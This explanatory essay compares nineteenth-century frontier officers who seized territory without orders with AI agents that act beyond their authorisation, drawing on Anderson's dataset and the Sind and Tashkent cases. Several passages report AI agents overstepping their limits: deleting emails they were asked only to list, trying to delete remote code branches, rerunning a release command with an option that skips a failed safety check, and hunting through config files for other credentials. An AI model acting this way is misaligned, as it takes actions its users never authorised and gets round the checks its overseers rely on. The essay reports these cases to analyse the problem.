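# Agents that exceed their authority: unauthorised territorial expansion and AI agents acting beyond their permissions

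## What it means for an agent to exceed its authority

In economics and law, an agent is a party that acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. A government is the principal of its officers on a distant frontier, and a person who gives a job to an AI agent is the principal of that agent. An AI agent is a model that carries out a job by taking a series of actions through software tools, with little human direction between steps. Overreach is any action by an agent beyond what its principal has agreed to.

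In 1843 Britain conquered Sind, now Sindh in Pakistan, a territory about the size of New York State, although the cabinet in London had neither ordered nor wanted the conquest. Sir Charles Napier, the commanding general there, had been instructed to conclude new treaties with the amirs, the region's ruling princes. According to Huttenback (1962), in *British Relations with Sind 1799-1843*, all but one of the amirs signed on 12 February. Napier kept marching on their capital, Hyderabad. Baluchi tribesmen loyal to the amirs then attacked the British residency, and on 17 February Napier routed the amirs' combined forces at Miani. Britain kept Sind and made Napier its governor. William Gladstone, then in the cabinet, later recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it". The political scientist Nicholas Anderson quotes him in *Inadvertent Expansion*, a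 study of territory that great powers acquired without having ordered it.

Now suppose that a developer asks a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs software, to inspect a database, and the agent deletes some of the records. Does the pattern behind the conquest help explain the deletion, or predict the next one? Historians of empire and researchers on AI agents have worked separately, and no published work appears to fully compare the two subjects. Any answer is therefore an inference from two bodies of evidence.

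### The principal-agent problem

The two bodies of evidence share a piece of economic theory called the principal-agent problem: whoever delegates a decision risks getting a different decision from the one they would have made. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, Anderson argues that the problem arises only when the agent knows things the principal does not (information asymmetry) and the two have different preferences. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) finds both conditions in software where AI agents work on tasks delegated by a principal.

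Sind met the information condition in two ways, through distance and through Napier's control of the reports. By Huttenback's account, the letter ordering Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, to do everything possible to avoid hostilities arrived three months after the battle. In his dispatch after Miani, Napier wrote that the amirs had signed on 14 February, although he already had letters from his own negotiator, James Outram, that dated the signing to the 12th. He never forwarded Outram's notes of the meetings, in which the amirs denied the charges against them. Ellenborough learned through a letter from London that the notes existed.

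An officer on the frontier and ministers in the capital can both sincerely pursue the national interest and still want different things. In Anderson's account, the officer is responsible for one stretch of territory, and the threats across its border are close and real to him. The ministers have to consider rival powers, neighbouring territories and politics at home, so the daily alarms of one frontier look small to them. As a result, the officer tends to want fast, aggressive action, while the ministers tend to want caution.

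*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) disputes that divergence is essential, arguing that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. That they are not sufficient is standard economics, since a principal who could see everything the agent sees could in theory write a contract that gave the agent enough reason to do what she wanted. The claim that they are not necessary matters more for AI. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of the company's coding agent, describes honest mistakes in which the agent treats a shared resource as one set aside for testing. An agent can make this mistake without having a goal at odds with the user's. Anderson counts differing perceptions among the sources of divergence, which brings the two positions closer, but the plain reading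 of his second condition, that the agent wants something else, may not fit every case of AI overreach.

Agents whom the principal cannot watch can create moral hazard, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) defines as agents taking greater risks than their principals would prefer because they do not bear the full consequences. Napier received £70,000 in prize money from the campaign, while others paid for its results. The politician Joseph Hume told the Commons that Sind was costing nearly £1 million a year. Napier was then reporting a healthy surplus, which Huttenback calls a gross misrepresentation. Frontier agents also had good reason to expect that a powerful state would support them whatever they had done. An AI agent collects no prize money, and whether the term "moral hazard" applies to it in more than a loose sense is an open question.

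In theory, the principal has three remedies, and *Inadvertent Expansion* explains why none of them helped empires much. Screening means choosing obedient agents, but a large empire had many posts to fill, some of them remote and unprestigious, and few candidates for each. Monitoring means watching what agents do, which was nearly impossible when news travelled by nineteenth-century ship and courier. Sanction means punishing disobedience and rewarding obedience, which was politically difficult because elites and the public at home tended to rally round the offender. Punishment did follow the annexation of Sind, when the East India Company, which governed British India, recalled Ellenborough in 1844. The official reasons were insubordination and absence from Bengal, though Huttenback takes the annexation and its expense to be the real motive. Napier stayed on as governor until 1847.

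Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the remedies will work any better on software. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail with agents that make decisions people cannot interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

### How a capital comes to keep what it did not order

The principal-agent problem explains the seizure of territory but not how the capital responds. Anderson therefore splits what he calls inadvertent expansion into two steps. First, people on the periphery (soldiers, colonial officials, traders, explorers) take territory without authorisation. They then present it to the capital as a fait accompli, which leaders can only undo or ratify after the fact. According to Anderson (2022), in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, nearly a quarter of important great-power expansions began on the periphery without authorisation.

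Leaders often find that they cannot give back a conquest they would never have ordered, and *Inadvertent Expansion* identifies three pressures that push them to accept it. Money has already been spent and lives lost, so withdrawal looks like waste. Domestic politics favours the nation's own people over foreigners, whoever started the fight. National honour is also now at stake in the territory. When Tsar Nicholas I learned that an explorer had annexed the Amur Basin without authority, he declared that where the Russian flag had once gone up it must never come down.

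Ratification in Sind was mostly a reluctant calculation. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister, rebuked Ellenborough for supposing that ministers' only role was to ratify what a governor-general had done. Peel thought the treatment of the amirs disgraceful but defended it in the Commons, which rejected a motion to restore them by 164 votes to 9.

Some agents deliberately exploited these pressures. When Cecil Rhodes moved into what became Rhodesia in 1890, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel obliged to rescue the expedition if it got into trouble. An agent who expects ratification has less reason to ask first, which makes unauthorised action more likely.

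According to Anderson, geopolitical risk is the most common reason leaders refuse territory taken without their permission. They may fear economic isolation, war with a regional power or, worst of all, a crisis with another great power. They are less willing to face these dangers than leaders who planned a conquest, because they could not choose its timing or prepare for the reaction. Sind carried little such risk, since the amirs had lost and no other powerful state had much interest in the place. Leaders also refuse territory for other reasons. Britain gave up a claim in the Transkei in southern Africa in 1835 because the land seemed worthless and the treatment of its people had caused revulsion, and President Grover Cleveland turned down Hawaii in 1893 mainly because he did not want it.

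Anderson built on earlier work and credits it. The historian John Galbraith wrote of the "man on the spot", the official whose local decisions led a reluctant empire to expand across an unstable frontier. David Fieldhouse used "colonial sub-imperialism" for expansion that the colonies themselves initiated. Paul MacDonald's "autonomous expansion" is nearly the same concept as Anderson's, and MacDonald traces it to long chains of delegation, from the capital to a proconsul to a local intermediary. Anderson prefers "inadvertent" because the word describes the capital, even though Napier himself acted knowingly.

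### Tasks, tools and credentials

An AI agent receives a task, tools and credentials, much as a frontier officer received a commission, some troops and a letter of instructions. Kolt describes the usual design as a language model surrounded by software, called scaffolding, that supplies planning, memory and access to tools. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the software passes it to the model with a list of available tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, the software carries out that action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops. Many tools also need credentials, the passwords and digital keys that determine whose rights apply. Even a small job can involve several sets of rights. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the example of writing tests for a new software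 feature, which may involve one permission system for documents and another for the code repository.

An AI agent is subject to two limits that are easily confused. Authorisation is what the principal has agreed the agent may do, while permission is what the computer system technically lets it do. If a developer asks an agent to report duplicate entries in a customer database, for example, the agent might connect through the developer's own account, which can read, edit and delete. The agent is authorised only to read the data but also has permission to delete it, so removing the duplicates would trigger no error message or alarm. Conversely, an agent told to delete the duplicates but given a read-only account has authorisation without permission.

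*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines *K* as the set of actions an agent is technically capable of, given its model, tools and credentials, and *A* as the ceiling its principal has set on its authority. The agent's effective authority at any moment lies within *A*, and enlarging *K* does not change *A*. For example, a research agent may be able to compose a valid order to a stockbroker and still have no authority to place it.

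The obvious response is to narrow an agent's permissions until they match what it is authorised to do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends grants as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a table. This helps, but someone has to set the right limits for every task, and people are not especially good at it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared users approving each action, a model reviewing actions automatically, and users writing general rules in advance. The users' rules let through more actions outside the assigned task than either alternative. Approving each action also has a weakness, since users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of the requests they see. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on most plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude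 Code*), so for many users software now decides whether to allow a particular action.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested whether AI agents that complete a task also stay within their instructions. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the specific actions that would exceed it. They ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it, and deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible. Of 6,327 runs that completed the task, 1,209 (19%) also included an unauthorised action, so completing a task is poor evidence that an agent stayed within its instructions. The true figure could well be higher, because the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance.

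### Four kinds of overreach

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a woman asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. While making the list, the agent deletes a handful of emails. They were promotions, and she loses nothing of value, but she had not given the agent that decision to make. How to classify the deletion depends on what she had said.

If she had written "delete nothing", the agent would have disobeyed a clear order. Frontier officers also disobeyed clear orders. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who fought for France in Algeria, recommended burning one's instructions to avoid being tempted to read them.

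If she had written "tidy up my inbox", the agent would have interpreted a vague order too broadly. Anthropic describes a user who asked its coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Sind largely belongs here too, which complicates the usual account of simple insubordination. Hansard's *The Ameers of Scinde* records a Commons debate in February 1844 in which Lord Ashley read out a statement made by Ellenborough in November 1842 that any amir who committed an overt act of hostility would forfeit all his possessions. Ashley also quoted Napier, who had written a month before that statement that the British "only want a fair pretext to coerce the Ameers". A conditional order like Ellenborough's rewards an agent for bringing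 the condition about, and Napier's continued advance did bring it about. He plainly exceeded his authority if judged by London's wishes, but the case is much less clear if he is judged by Ellenborough's orders.

The woman asked for suggestions and did not mention deletion, so the agent acted without an order. Adolph Lüderitz, a German trader, likewise had no government authorisation when he annexed land in what is now Namibia. Anthropic's automated check treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Applying that rule to every action would be impractical, because an agent that asked about everything would save nobody any work. Anthropic exempts routine edits inside the user's own project from it.

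The remaining kind is breaking a technical barrier. It has no good counterpart on the frontier, because London could forbid a general to cross a river but could not physically stop him, whereas software can block an action. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release new code failed a preliminary safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys that might work. An agent can break a barrier while pursuing a clear and legitimate order, so this kind often overlaps with the others.

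These categories don't explain why the agent acted as it did. Anthropic instead sorts dangerous actions by cause: excessive eagerness to help, honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. Any of the four could have led the agent to delete the same emails from that inbox.

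## How often frontier agents took territory without orders, 1816–2014

Sind is one of 55 unauthorised conquests and annexations that Anderson lists in *Inadvertent Expansion*. He collected 258 cases of territorial expansion by great powers between 1816 and 2014, and found enough evidence in 251 of them to judge whether the capital had approved the move beforehand. The 55 cases are 22% of those 251. If all seven undecided cases had also been unauthorised, the share would be 24%.

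Britain accounts for 20 of the 55 cases and France for 19. Russia has seven, Germany and Japan have four each, and the United States has one, Andrew Jackson's invasion of Spanish Florida in 1818. The territories range from Tahiti, which France annexed in 1842, to Manchuria, a region of tens of millions of people that Japan had conquered by 1932. Twenty-four of the cases are in sub-Saharan Africa.

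### What Anderson counted

An expansion had to meet five conditions to be included in the dataset. It had to be coercive, which excludes the American purchase of Alaska in 1867. The land had to be foreign, which excludes Russia's conquest of the Caucasus, since Persia had formally ceded that territory in 1828. Someone had to live there or claim it. The great power had to intend to stay, which excludes military occupations such as that of the Saar after the First World War. The expansion also had to succeed, which excludes Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941.

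Anderson then coded an expansion as intentional if he found that the head of state or government, or a minister responsible for foreign affairs, defence or colonies, had ordered or approved it in advance. In wartime, an order from the military high command was also enough. He coded an expansion as inadvertent, his term for unauthorised, if a primary source or at least two secondary sources indicated that no such person had approved it. According to his notes, three of the 55 cases do not meet this standard of evidence.

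This rule treats the capital as the only principal. The coding of Sind therefore does not depend on whether Ellenborough's threat to the amirs amounted to an order, because Ellenborough governed India and was not a minister in London. An officer who fully obeyed his immediate superior could still have carried out an unauthorised conquest in Anderson's sense. The 22% measures how often capitals lost control over expansion, and individual officers may have disobeyed less often.

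The total would also change somewhat if a historian grouped the events differently. Togoland, a German colony, appears twice because both Britain and France took territory there in August 1914. Japan's seizure of three groups of German islands in the Pacific two months later counts as three cases. The 55 cases are therefore not 55 independent decisions.

It is hard to find out who ordered a conquest. Historians have written much more about why empires wanted a territory, and how they ruled it, than about who decided to take it. In many accounts, "Russia" or "the British Empire" simply acquires a place. The fact that a government kept a territory doesn't show that it had wanted it all along. Some codings are contested, including that of Tashkent, which Russian troops took in 1865.

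Anderson has published the dataset with a codebook that gives a short narrative, a justification and the sources for each case, so other scholars can check his judgements. According to his George Washington University faculty page, *Dr.Nicholas Anderson*, the book won a best book award for 2026 from the International Studies Association's security section, though this does not show that his 251 coding decisions are correct.

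### The telegraph and geopolitical risk

In November 1878 the British colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, complained about his official in southern Africa: "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." Shortly afterwards the official conquered Zululand on his own initiative. This difficulty was common. *Inadvertent Expansion* reports that getting a reply to a message from the capital took at least five months for the Amur Basin in 1850 and about four months for Burma in 1852.

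If slow communication helped cause unauthorised expansion, such expansion should have been rarer where the telegraph had arrived. Anderson recorded whether each territory had a station connected to the global telegraph network when the great power took it. The following table is based on his figures.

| | Unauthorised | Intentional | Total | Unauthorised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 10 | 121 | 131 | 8% |
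| No telegraph station | 45 | 75 | 120 | 38% |
| All classified cases | 55 | 196 | 251 | 22% |

About 8% of expansions (10 of 131) were unauthorised when there was a station in the territory, compared with about 38% (45 of 120) when there was not.

A rise in deliberate conquests can't explain most of the gap. They did become more common during the late nineteenth-century scramble for colonies and the two world wars, when the telegraph network was spreading or already in place, and that alone would lower the unauthorised share. But if there had been only 75 deliberate expansions into territories with a telegraph, the same number as into territories without one, the ten unauthorised expansions would still have been just 12% of the total.

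Six of those ten cases are seizures of German colonies during the First World War, and Anderson suggests that wartime confusion may have helped the men on the spot. The other four are western Malaya in 1874, North Borneo in 1888, eastern Morocco in 1904 and Manchuria, where the Japanese army acted without Tokyo's approval despite having modern communications. A fast connection to the capital clearly did not guarantee obedience. Governments also expanded deliberately 75 times without a station in the territory. They could plan a conquest and send the order by ship, but they could not supervise it that way.

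The telegraph solved only part of the problem. Cables reached coasts long before the interior, and frontier officers could still slant their reports, as Napier had, or ignore orders that arrived in time.

The measure is also indirect. Anderson recorded telegraph stations in the territory the great power took, not at the officer's headquarters. An officer with a working line to the capital would therefore count as having no telegraph if he marched into a region without one. Such errors would probably make the telegraph's effect look smaller than it was, but measuring the difference would require rechecking each case.

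Anderson also compared expansions by geopolitical risk. He counted an expansion as risky if the territory bordered another great power or belonged to another great power, its ally, or a strong regional state such as Mexico or the Ottoman Empire. An expansion that broke an agreement with another great power about the territory also counted. Unauthorised expansions made up 9% of the risky cases and 32% of the others.

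The 9% may reflect leaders' caution much more than that of frontier officers. In Anderson's theory, risk matters mainly when leaders decide whether to ratify an acquisition, and the dataset excludes territories they refused. The figures therefore don't establish that officers avoided dangerous targets.

### Allowing for other explanations

Simple comparisons can mislead, because the telegraph spread over time and reached nearby places first. An apparent effect of the telegraph could really be an effect of the date or of distance. Anderson dealt with this by running a regression, a statistical method that estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding other factors constant. His version, a linear probability model, treats the chance that an expansion was unauthorised as a sum:

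chance = constant − 0.234 × telegraph − 0.140 × risk + the contributions of the controls

Telegraph equals 1 if the territory had a station and 0 if it did not, and risk is also coded as 1 or 0. The controls are the year, the distance from the capital, whether the expansion was part of a wider war, and whether the great power gained the territory by diplomacy or conquest. They also include the power's relative strength, whether it was a democracy, and how well its government could collect information about its own population and territory.

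The coefficients are in percentage points. A telegraph station is associated with a chance about 23 points lower, and risk with a chance 14 points lower. Anderson writes "23 percent less likely", which a reader could easily take as a relative change. Starting from 38%, a fall of 23 points leaves about 15%, whereas a relative fall of 23% would leave about 29%.

Both estimates are smaller than the raw gaps of 30 and 23 points, so the other factors account for part of the pattern. Both are also imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly 9 to 38 points for the telegraph and 3 to 25 points for risk. None of the controls is statistically significant at the 5% level, though the year comes close. Democracies and autocracies had similar records, as did strong and weak great powers.

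The telegraph result held up when Anderson changed the statistical model, used other measures of distance and regime type, and controlled for each great power and each region in turn. The risk result lost its statistical significance when he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, where the risk of confronting a strong state was often low. Anderson reasonably finds this unsurprising, since the region supplies 44% of the unauthorised cases. But because the result depends heavily on this one region, the link between low risk and unauthorised expansion is much less secure as a general rule than the link with poor communications.

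Even the telegraph result may have another explanation. Territories with a telegraph station were probably richer and better connected than those without, so ministers may have paid more attention to them and planned their conquest themselves. None of the controls directly measures how much a territory was worth to the capital. If the telegraph itself did lower the share of unauthorised cases, it may have done so by discouraging officers from acting alone, or by letting ministers hear of an unauthorised advance early enough to stop or reverse it. The table cannot distinguish between these effects because it includes only successful expansions.

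### The conquests that capitals refused

France acquired Tonkin, in what is now northern Vietnam, in 1883 after a naval officer named Henri Rivière seized it without authorisation. Another officer, François Garnier, had done much the same ten years earlier. *Inadvertent Expansion* recounts that Garnier was killed, and that the French government returned the territory to the Vietnamese authorities because it worried about how Germany and Britain would react. Both men exceeded their authority, but the dataset includes only Rivière's conquest.

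The count also excludes every territory that a capital refused. The 22% is therefore a share of successful expansions, not a rate of disobedience. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many officers had the opportunity to seize territory without orders, including those who did not take it. The 22% can't usefully be compared with the 19% that Zhang and colleagues found in their tests of AI agents, because the 19% is a share of all completed runs, including the uneventful ones. Nobody has a comparable count of uneventful years on the frontier.

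Anderson left out failures because they are hard to find. When an officer claimed land and the capital ignored or quietly overruled him, the episode was often too minor to appear in histories or published government papers. Failed attempts at deliberate expansion are also hard to identify, because they look like ordinary wars or short occupations. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, counted both failed and successful attempts at conquest, but his data begin in 1918, and 54 of Anderson's 55 unauthorised cases happened before then.

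Leaving out the attempts that governments refused to accept probably makes unauthorised action look rarer than it was. Anderson thinks it plausible that unauthorised expansions failed more often than planned ones, since the men behind them had fewer resources and their governments could still refuse the territory. If, for illustration, half of unauthorised attempts and a fifth of planned ones failed, the 55 unauthorised successes would imply 110 attempts and the 196 planned successes would imply 245, so 31% of all attempts would have been unauthorised.

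Embarrassment is another source of bias. Losing control of an officer made leaders look incompetent, so they had reason to hide it. Some may have distorted or destroyed records, which would make an unauthorised conquest look deliberate. Anderson concludes that unauthorised expansion was probably even more common than he could document.

He may well be right, but governments could also have reason to deceive the other way. A minister who privately encouraged a conquest might want rival powers to believe a reckless general was responsible. If historians accepted that story, a deliberate expansion would appear among the 55. How often this happened is unknown, so 22% is best treated as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low, with somewhat better reasons for thinking it too low.

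### After 1945

There is no documented case of unauthorised expansion by a great power since Manchuria. *Inadvertent Expansion* attributes this partly to better communications and partly to firmer civilian control over armed forces. Serving officers' share of cabinet posts worldwide fell from about 12% in 1975 to about 2% in 2008.

There are too few cases since 1945 to confirm that explanation. Anderson's dataset contains 254 great-power expansions up to 1945 and only four afterwards: China's conquests of Tibet, the Dachen Islands and the Paracel Islands, and Russia's conquest of Crimea. None of the four was unauthorised, but if the earlier rate of 22% still applied, that would happen by chance about 37% of the time. Britain and France, which accounted for 39 of the 55 earlier unauthorised expansions, also stop counting as great powers in the dataset during the 1940s.

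The years between Manchuria and 1945 are more informative, because great powers took a lot of territory in the Second World War and Anderson codes none of it as unauthorised. The coding rule still affects this result, because it counts a wartime conquest as intentional if the high command ordered it.

Soldiers of smaller states have also seized territory without authorisation. Altman and the political scientist Melissa Lee collected data on attempts at conquest since 1950, and according to Anderson, about one in five may have involved soldiers acting without orders from civilian superiors. In April 1983, for example, Nigerian forces under General Muhammadu Buhari seized several islands in Lake Chad against the orders of President Shehu Shagari. In 1984 the commander of the Thai army ordered the capture of disputed villages on the border with Laos, apparently without the prime minister's approval.

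One in five is close to Anderson's 22%, but the two figures measure different things. The later one includes failed attempts as well as successes, covers states of every size, and is qualified by the word "may". It also concerns a different relationship between agent and government. The head of the Thai army was one of the most senior people in the state, rather than an obscure officer months away from the capital, and he lacked the civilian government's authority.

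These soldiers had radios and telephones, so slow communication is a poor explanation for what they did. Altman and Lee (2022) argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that officers often seize small pieces of disputed land to win promotion or political office, especially in countries where the army has a lot of political power, and that the value of the land explains little. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and also finds officers' ambitions among the common motives, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). If this is right, a government that can reach its officers instantly may still fail to restrain them, because they expect to gain from the seizure and do not much fear punishment.

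The most recent possible case involving a great power is disputed. On 12 April 2014, Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, crossed into eastern Ukraine with 52 lightly armed volunteers. They joined local militias and seized government buildings in the city of Slovyansk, and the fighting grew into the war in the Donbas. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites the historian Mark Galeotti and the journalist Anna Arutunyan, who believe Girkin was defying Moscow. Girkin himself said he had pulled the trigger of the war, although he had an obvious interest in claiming credit.

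On this account, Moscow behaved much as London had over Sind. It was reluctant at first, but in August it sent about 6,500 troops to support a war it had not chosen. Arutunyan thinks it did so partly because President Vladimir Putin feared that backing away would make him look weak. But a government that wanted to deny its involvement might also have sent a retired officer with a few dozen volunteers. Anderson acknowledges that much about those early months remains unknown, and the Donbas is not among his 258 cases.

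## Russia at Chimkent and Tashkent, 1864–1866

Anderson counts Russia's capture of Tashkent in June 1865 as an unauthorised conquest. The historian Alexander Morrison argues in *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?* (2014) that the Russian government had at least tacitly authorised it. Many of the letters between the commander and his superiors survive, so historians can compare his orders with his actions.

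By the early 1860s Russia had two lines of forts on the Kazakh steppe, one reaching south from Orenburg, at the foot of the Urals, and the other from Omsk in Western Siberia. A gap of more than 1,000 km separated them. To the south lay the Khanate of Kokand, a militarily weak Muslim state of about 1.5 million people, which included the cities of Chimkent (now Shymkent in Kazakhstan) and Tashkent (now the capital of Uzbekistan). Officials in Saint Petersburg broadly agreed that the army should join the two lines, but they disagreed about where the new frontier should run.

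Tsar Alexander II had the final say. His foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, disliked using force for minor interests and worried about Britain's reaction, while the war minister, Dmitry Miliutin, was readier to advance. The governors at Orenburg and Omsk commanded separate forces and often quarrelled. According to Anderson's chapter *Inadvertent Expansion on the Eurasian Steppe*, Orenburg had a telegraph line to Saint Petersburg, but messages took a month to travel the remaining 1,500 km to the front. An officer there therefore waited at least two months for a reply from the capital.

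### Suzaq and Aulie-Ata

In February 1863 a committee of ministers and governors put off joining the lines and approved a reconnaissance instead. The job went to Lieutenant Colonel Mikhail Cherniaev, a decorated Crimean War veteran who was impatient with his superiors. General Bezak, the governor of Orenburg, instructed him to behave as peaceably as possible and to use weapons only "in case of extreme necessity". On 30 May Cherniaev reached the Kokandian town of Suzaq, came under fire and bombarded the town until it surrendered.

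As Morrison points out, the committee had allowed Cherniaev to send a mobile force to probe Suzaq's defences, but he went beyond his instructions by taking the fortress. Anderson writes that news of the capture shocked Bezak, but within weeks Bezak was urging Miliutin to continue the reconnaissance towards the next town. Miliutin used the easy victory to press Gorchakov, who had been resisting an advance, and Gorchakov gave way. On 1 August the two ministers proposed joining the lines at once, and the tsar agreed.

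Miliutin set out the plan for the following year in January 1864. Troops from Siberia would take the town of Aulie-Ata, and the frontier would run from there to Suzaq along the Qara-Tau mountains. In a second move, the frontier would shift south to the River Arys and pass through Chimkent. General Duhamel, the governor of Western Siberia, repeated this wording in his March orders to Cherniaev, whom Miliutin had transferred to the Siberian command. In April Miliutin told Bezak that the second move would come "when the time is favorable", but he did not say who would decide when that was.

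Cherniaev set out with 2,500 men and took Aulie-Ata on 4 June. Two days later he wrote home that this was "the final goal proposed for the force's activities this year". By the end of the month the lines had been joined and he had been promoted to major general.

### Chimkent

In the first week of July, Cherniaev wrote to Duhamel that Kokandian troops were gathering and that he would advance towards Chimkent, about 160 km away, and act there "according to circumstances". He arrived on 19 July with 1,400 men and beat a Kokandian force outside the city, but he had too few troops to storm it and returned to Aulie-Ata.

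In August he told the general staff, "I have decided to conquer Chimkent on my own responsibility." He marched on 12 September, before any reply could have reached him, and took the city on the 21st. According to Russian accounts, he led the storming party himself through a water channel under the walls.

Miliutin was alarmed when he learned what Cherniaev had tried in July and what he now intended. He wrote that the government had never planned such an extension of the frontier, and complained that "communications are so slow that any instructions arrive too late". The next day he telegraphed Duhamel to stop Cherniaev from going further than planned, but this had no effect. A few weeks later, when he heard that Chimkent had fallen, he asked who could guarantee that Cherniaev wouldn't go on to Tashkent and then Kokand.

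The tsar called the capture of Chimkent "a glorious affair" and awarded Cherniaev the Order of St George, third class. Duhamel supported him too, arguing that a Kokandian garrison there could have cut communications between the Russian forces at Aulie-Ata and those further west. Miliutin grudgingly accepted this. Gorchakov wanted to withdraw, but Russia kept the town because of the tsar's enthusiasm.

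### The failed assault on Tashkent

Four days after taking Chimkent, Cherniaev informed Duhamel that he was advancing on Tashkent, 120 km further south. He wrote that he intended only to keep the city from the emir of Bukhara, a neighbouring ruler who was said to want it, and not to occupy it himself. He reached the walls on 2 October with about 1,500 men and opened fire. His troops charged, believing the guns had breached the wall, but found it intact. Sixteen of them died and 62 were wounded.

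Duhamel heard about the defeat from private letters that arrived in early November. *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865* (Morrison, 2014) quotes his rebuke to Cherniaev, in which he said that three reports from mid-October had not mentioned the assault. He feared that Miliutin would hear the news through Orenburg first and think Duhamel was hiding it. He also could not understand how a simple reconnaissance had turned into the storming of a city of 100,000 people.

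Cherniaev replied that he had reported the assault in his dispatch of 11 October, one of the three that Duhamel had listed. Historians still disagree about whether he deliberately delayed reporting it. David MacKenzie concludes that he did, and Morrison thinks MacKenzie is probably right, while Matthew Jamison considers a week's delay in writing up the attack entirely understandable.

Details of the losses reached Saint Petersburg only in late November, and until then ministers made policy without them. On 31 October Gorchakov, who knew that Cherniaev had advanced, wrote that Russia was firmly resolved to take no more land and that any troops in Tashkent should leave. On 9 November Miliutin wrote that nobody in the capital could decide exactly where the border between Chimkent and Tashkent should run, and that it would be better to leave this to Cherniaev on the spot. On 21 November Gorchakov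 drafted a circular assuring the European powers that Russia's advance would end at Chimkent. On 2 December, after the details of the losses had arrived, the tsar wrote that he regretted a "useless assault".

### The capture of Tashkent

Early in 1865 the government created a new province from its conquests and put Cherniaev in charge of it, under the governor of Orenburg. His superiors then gave him several instructions about Tashkent that were hard to reconcile.

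On 2 February Miliutin wrote to Orenburg that Cherniaev should "undertake nothing" against Tashkent without specific orders and reinforcements. On 23 February Gorchakov told the new governor, General Kryzhanovskii, that Russia would not annex the city but would benefit if it broke away from Kokand. Two days later Kryzhanovskii instructed Cherniaev to help the party in Tashkent that favoured separation, and to guide the city towards becoming a state independent of Kokand and Bukhara but "a vassal of Russia". Kryzhanovskii planned to visit the province that summer and asked Cherniaev to make no move before he arrived.

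On 23 April, two months after Kryzhanovskii had written, Cherniaev replied that no frontier would be safe until Russia had solid influence inside the khanate. Within a week he was marching on Tashkent with about 1,300 men and 12 guns. On 2 May he reported that he had cut off the city's water supply and that the emir of Bukhara's scheming had compelled him to advance "without awaiting the arrival of reinforcements".

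A siege followed. On 11 June Cherniaev wrote to Kryzhanovskii that withdrawing would give the emir great prestige, so he had decided to take the city by force. He attacked four days later, though the letter would take a month to reach Orenburg. With 1,950 men he defeated a garrison that Anderson puts at 30,000. Tashkent surrendered on 17 June, by which time 28 Russians had died.

The news had reached Saint Petersburg by 20 July, when the interior minister wrote in his diary that no one knew why Cherniaev had taken the city. The tsar again spoke of glory and ordered rewards. Gorchakov and Miliutin still thought Cherniaev should eventually withdraw and leave Tashkent independent. But the emir of Bukhara was now demanding that the Russians leave, and neither minister would give way to him. Gorchakov wrote, "We cannot retreat now." Britain largely accepted Russia's assurances, which weakened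 the case for withdrawal.

Cherniaev kept defying his superiors and mismanaged the occupation's finances. The tsar ordered his recall in November 1865, but Cherniaev did not reach the capital until the end of April 1866. Gorchakov and Miliutin received him coldly, but the tsar embraced him. In August Kryzhanovskii formally annexed Tashkent, after renewed conflict with Bukhara had ended the plan for an independent city.

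### Was it disobedience?

Anderson concludes that Cherniaev exceeded his orders at Chimkent and disregarded them at Tashkent. Morrison doubts that the orders were clear enough for him to disobey, and also doubts that officials in St Petersburg were as surprised as they later said.

He shows that the idea of taking Tashkent was years old. A governor of Orenburg had proposed extending the frontier to the city in 1858. Bezak took up the idea in 1861, complaining that the steppe forts and their garrisons cost up to 700,000 roubles a year while the tax on the nomads around them raised no more than 200,000. He argued that Tashkent lay in a region with grain, timber and trade. Duhamel thought the benefits of conquering it were illusory and later proposed making it a client state instead. The finance minister opposed any further advance because Russia lacked the money to develop new land. The government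 had therefore neither adopted the conquest of Tashkent as policy nor ruled it out for good.

The plan for Chimkent was contradictory. Officials wanted a "natural" frontier along a river or mountain range, in country that none of them had seen. They chose the Arys and put Chimkent on the line, but the town lies on the far side of the river. Gorchakov later admitted that they had thought it was on the Russian side. Morrison argues that Cherniaev could fairly say he had been ordered both to take Chimkent and not to go beyond the Arys. *The Search for a ‘Natural’ Frontier and the Fall of Tashkent, 1863–5* (2020), a chapter in Morrison's later book, attributes Cherniaev's apparent disobedience to such ambiguities and above all to Russian ignorance of the region's geography.

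Kokand had a garrison in Tashkent, and Morrison finds it hard to see how Cherniaev could have followed Kryzhanovskii's instruction to create a Russian vassal state there without attacking the city and driving the garrison out.

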